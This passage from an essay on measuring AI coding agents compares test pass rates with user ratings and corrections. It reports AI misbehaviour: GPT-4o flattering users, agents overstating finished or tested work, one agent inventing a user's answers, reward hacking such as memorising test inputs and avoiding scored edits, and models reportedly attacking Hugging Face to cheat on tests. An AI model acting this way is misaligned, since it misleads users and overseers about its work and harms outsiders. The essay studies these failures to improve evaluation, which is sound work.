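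Another objection is that studies with people cost too much. Wang and colleagues accept that they are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, but think cheaper substitutes can serve much of the same purpose. They suggest simulated users, votes collected during normal use, and formulas that estimate how complex or readable code is. This only partly answers the objection, because someone has to check the substitutes against real people, and simulated users are often too patient. A model can also score well on a formula without helping anyone. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to get a better complexity score. Cost is less of a problem for companies with a popular product. According to Wang and colleagues, Cursor learned from more than 400 million accept-or-reject decisions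 a day that when to suggest code matters as much as what to suggest.

The last objection is that these are product problems, which model builders should leave to the teams that design the interface. Wang and colleagues reply that agents won't become good collaborators unless researchers train them for collaboration. They cite the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, when OpenAI brought human preferences into training. The critics are right that product teams can best collect the data, since they have the users. But an interface can't fix everything, and product teams rarely publish results that would let a buyer compare agents. This example supports the reply, although OpenAI's later experience with ChatGPT shows a danger in training on what users like.

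### When users approve bad work

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

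The new model did well on OpenAI's usual evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The user test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that OpenAI had trained the model to earn. Since the company changed several things at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed to the problem. Although this case concerns a chatbot, a coding agent can flatter its user too. If the shop owner suggests storing customers' passwords as plain text, an agent that praises the idea and carries it out may get a better rating than one that objects.

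Users also approve bad work because they don't notice what is wrong with it. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of the conversations with failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

That figure is too high to apply to agents. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so they could not include a complaint about the reply. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. The researchers also gave 2,000 single-message requests to newer models. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that something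 is broken. Users of coding agents may therefore notice more failures than the average chatbot user.

A developer's silence is weak evidence that an agent's work is good. One measure based on *SWE-chat* counts an agent's answer as accepted unless the developer's next message pushes back, so it can count a faulty answer as accepted when the developer misses the fault.

Agents can also hide faults by overstating what they have done. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, looked for messages that would leave a reasonable user believing the work was better, more complete or better tested than the evidence showed. A model judge found such messages in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. The overstatement was severe, meaning blatant or with serious consequences, in 1.8% of all sessions (about 86). To reduce false alarms, a second model argued against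 each severe verdict before deciding whether to keep it.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview its user about a plan, but its question tool returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up a decision for each one, saved them all in a file for other agents to follow, and presented them as the user's own. The user noticed and asked where the answers had come from.

Not every overstatement fools the user, and Transluce didn't measure how many did. The rate of severe overstatements also depends on who is using the agent and for what, since only 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions had one. But an overstatement that fools the user improves almost every user-centred measure. The user is happier, sends fewer corrections and spends less time on review. If a false claim that all the tests pass cuts an eight-minute review to two minutes, the agent appears to save six more minutes. Asking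 users how much time they saved wouldn't correct this, because METR's trial showed that they can misjudge even whether they worked faster or slower.

### Harm to people other than the user

Suppose the shop's export saves customers' names and addresses in a folder that anyone on the internet can open. The owner gets the right orders, the accountant's totals match and the tests pass. The owner might give the agent the highest rating, and nobody would ask the customers to rate it.

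*SWE-chat* found more security warnings in agent-written code than in human-written code. A developer who asked for a feature may never learn about such a flaw, while the people who use the software bear the risk. An agent can also save its user time but leave colleagues with bloated code that takes longer to maintain. Measuring these harms requires separate checks, such as security scans, limits on what the agent may access, and reviews by someone who will have to maintain the code.

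Agents that pursue high test scores can also harm outsiders. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, in July 2026. The models also attacked several other victims, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

### Agents that learn to satisfy the grader

Training an agent to pass tests reinforces whatever makes the tests pass, whether or not the user wanted it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

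Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried to measure this with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a 1,500-line reader for a common data format to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agent can run a visible set of tests, which check features one at a time. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a hidden test needs all three at once. The measure is

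gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but in Claude Code the pass rate on hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. The worst gaps grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which gives some support to the capability-first view.

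Some of the gap may come from honest mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, and an agent might by mistake build parts that don't work together. The user gets broken software either way, but a developer trying to fix the problem needs to know the cause, since an agent that makes honest mistakes may need more skill, while one that cheats needs different training.

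Cheating isn't inevitable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks where they could take shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates as low as 0%. Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

What counts as cheating also depends on the purpose of the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an auditing agent to examine how Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved SWE-bench Pro tasks. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had found the existing fix instead of working it out. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access. A user whose bug already has a published fix would be glad if the agent found it, but the original score was a poor guide to how the model would do on a bug that nobody had fixed.

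### Training on either kind of measure

Cursor has trained agents on both test results and users' reactions, and found that agents exploit both. It reports unexpected reward hacking during the training of its Composer 2.5 model, where tests supplied the reward. When it trains Composer on users' reactions, it can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that this training raised the persistence of the agent's edits by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

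Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail. At another point it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward couldn't penalise unwritten code. A company that treated more questions as a sign of better collaboration would have thought the agent was improving. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the agent was making far fewer edits.

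Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder to get faulty work past real users than past tests, because users are trying to get something done. That is probably true of faults that stop them from working, but users' judgement offers much less protection against a security hole or a false claim that nobody checks.

Problems like these are easier to find with a second measure that the training didn't target. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a training run at the AI company Poolside whose SWE-bench Pro score rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put a fairly small model first on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because the model hadn't improved as much on other benchmarks, and found that the test environments still contained the projects' full history. OpenAI also had a second source of evidence, its expert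 testers, but overruled them.

This is a strong reason to report accuracy and user-centred measures separately, and to keep at least one measure of each kind out of training. Averaging them into a single score would hide the problem. Suppose an agent has a pass rate of 80% and satisfies 60% of its users, for an average of 70%. Its developer then trains it on ratings, and the pass rate falls to 70% while satisfaction rises to 85%. The average rises to 77.5%, although the agent now gets more of its work wrong.

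### Which measures suit which decision

A buyer can use pass rates to rule out weak agents with little effort, then try the remaining two or three on its own work. A designer can use Wang and colleagues' four qualities as a checklist, even without agreed ways to score them.

For forecasting, accuracy should count most. A forecaster wants to know what agents can do under fixed conditions, while satisfaction also depends on what users expect. But someone still has to audit the successes for cheating. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure a robust measure of the model's ability.

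When an agent works unattended, there are no corrections to count, and a rating may come too late to prevent any harm. The important questions are how often the agent fails badly and whether its reports are true. If 1.8% of sessions contained a severe overstatement and sessions were independent, a team that ran 100 sessions would have an 84% chance of at least one such overstatement. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, so a short trial can't establish that an agent is safe to leave alone.

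| Decision | Suitable measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Pass rates for a shortlist, then logged time, corrections and later repairs on the buyer's own jobs, assigned at random | A small trial may not separate similar agents, and new models soon replace the ones tested |
| Designing an agent | Randomised live tests of ratings, corrections and retained code, with hidden tests and expert review kept out of training | Users miss some faults, and an agent trained on their reactions may learn to please them or avoid blame |
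| Forecasting capability | Accuracy on new tasks of known difficulty, with checks for leaked answers and cheating | The result can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats cheating, and doesn't show how much time users would save |
| Running unattended work | Hidden tests, security checks, and comparison of the agent's reports with its logs | Rare failures take many runs to detect, and the checks cover only problems that someone anticipated |
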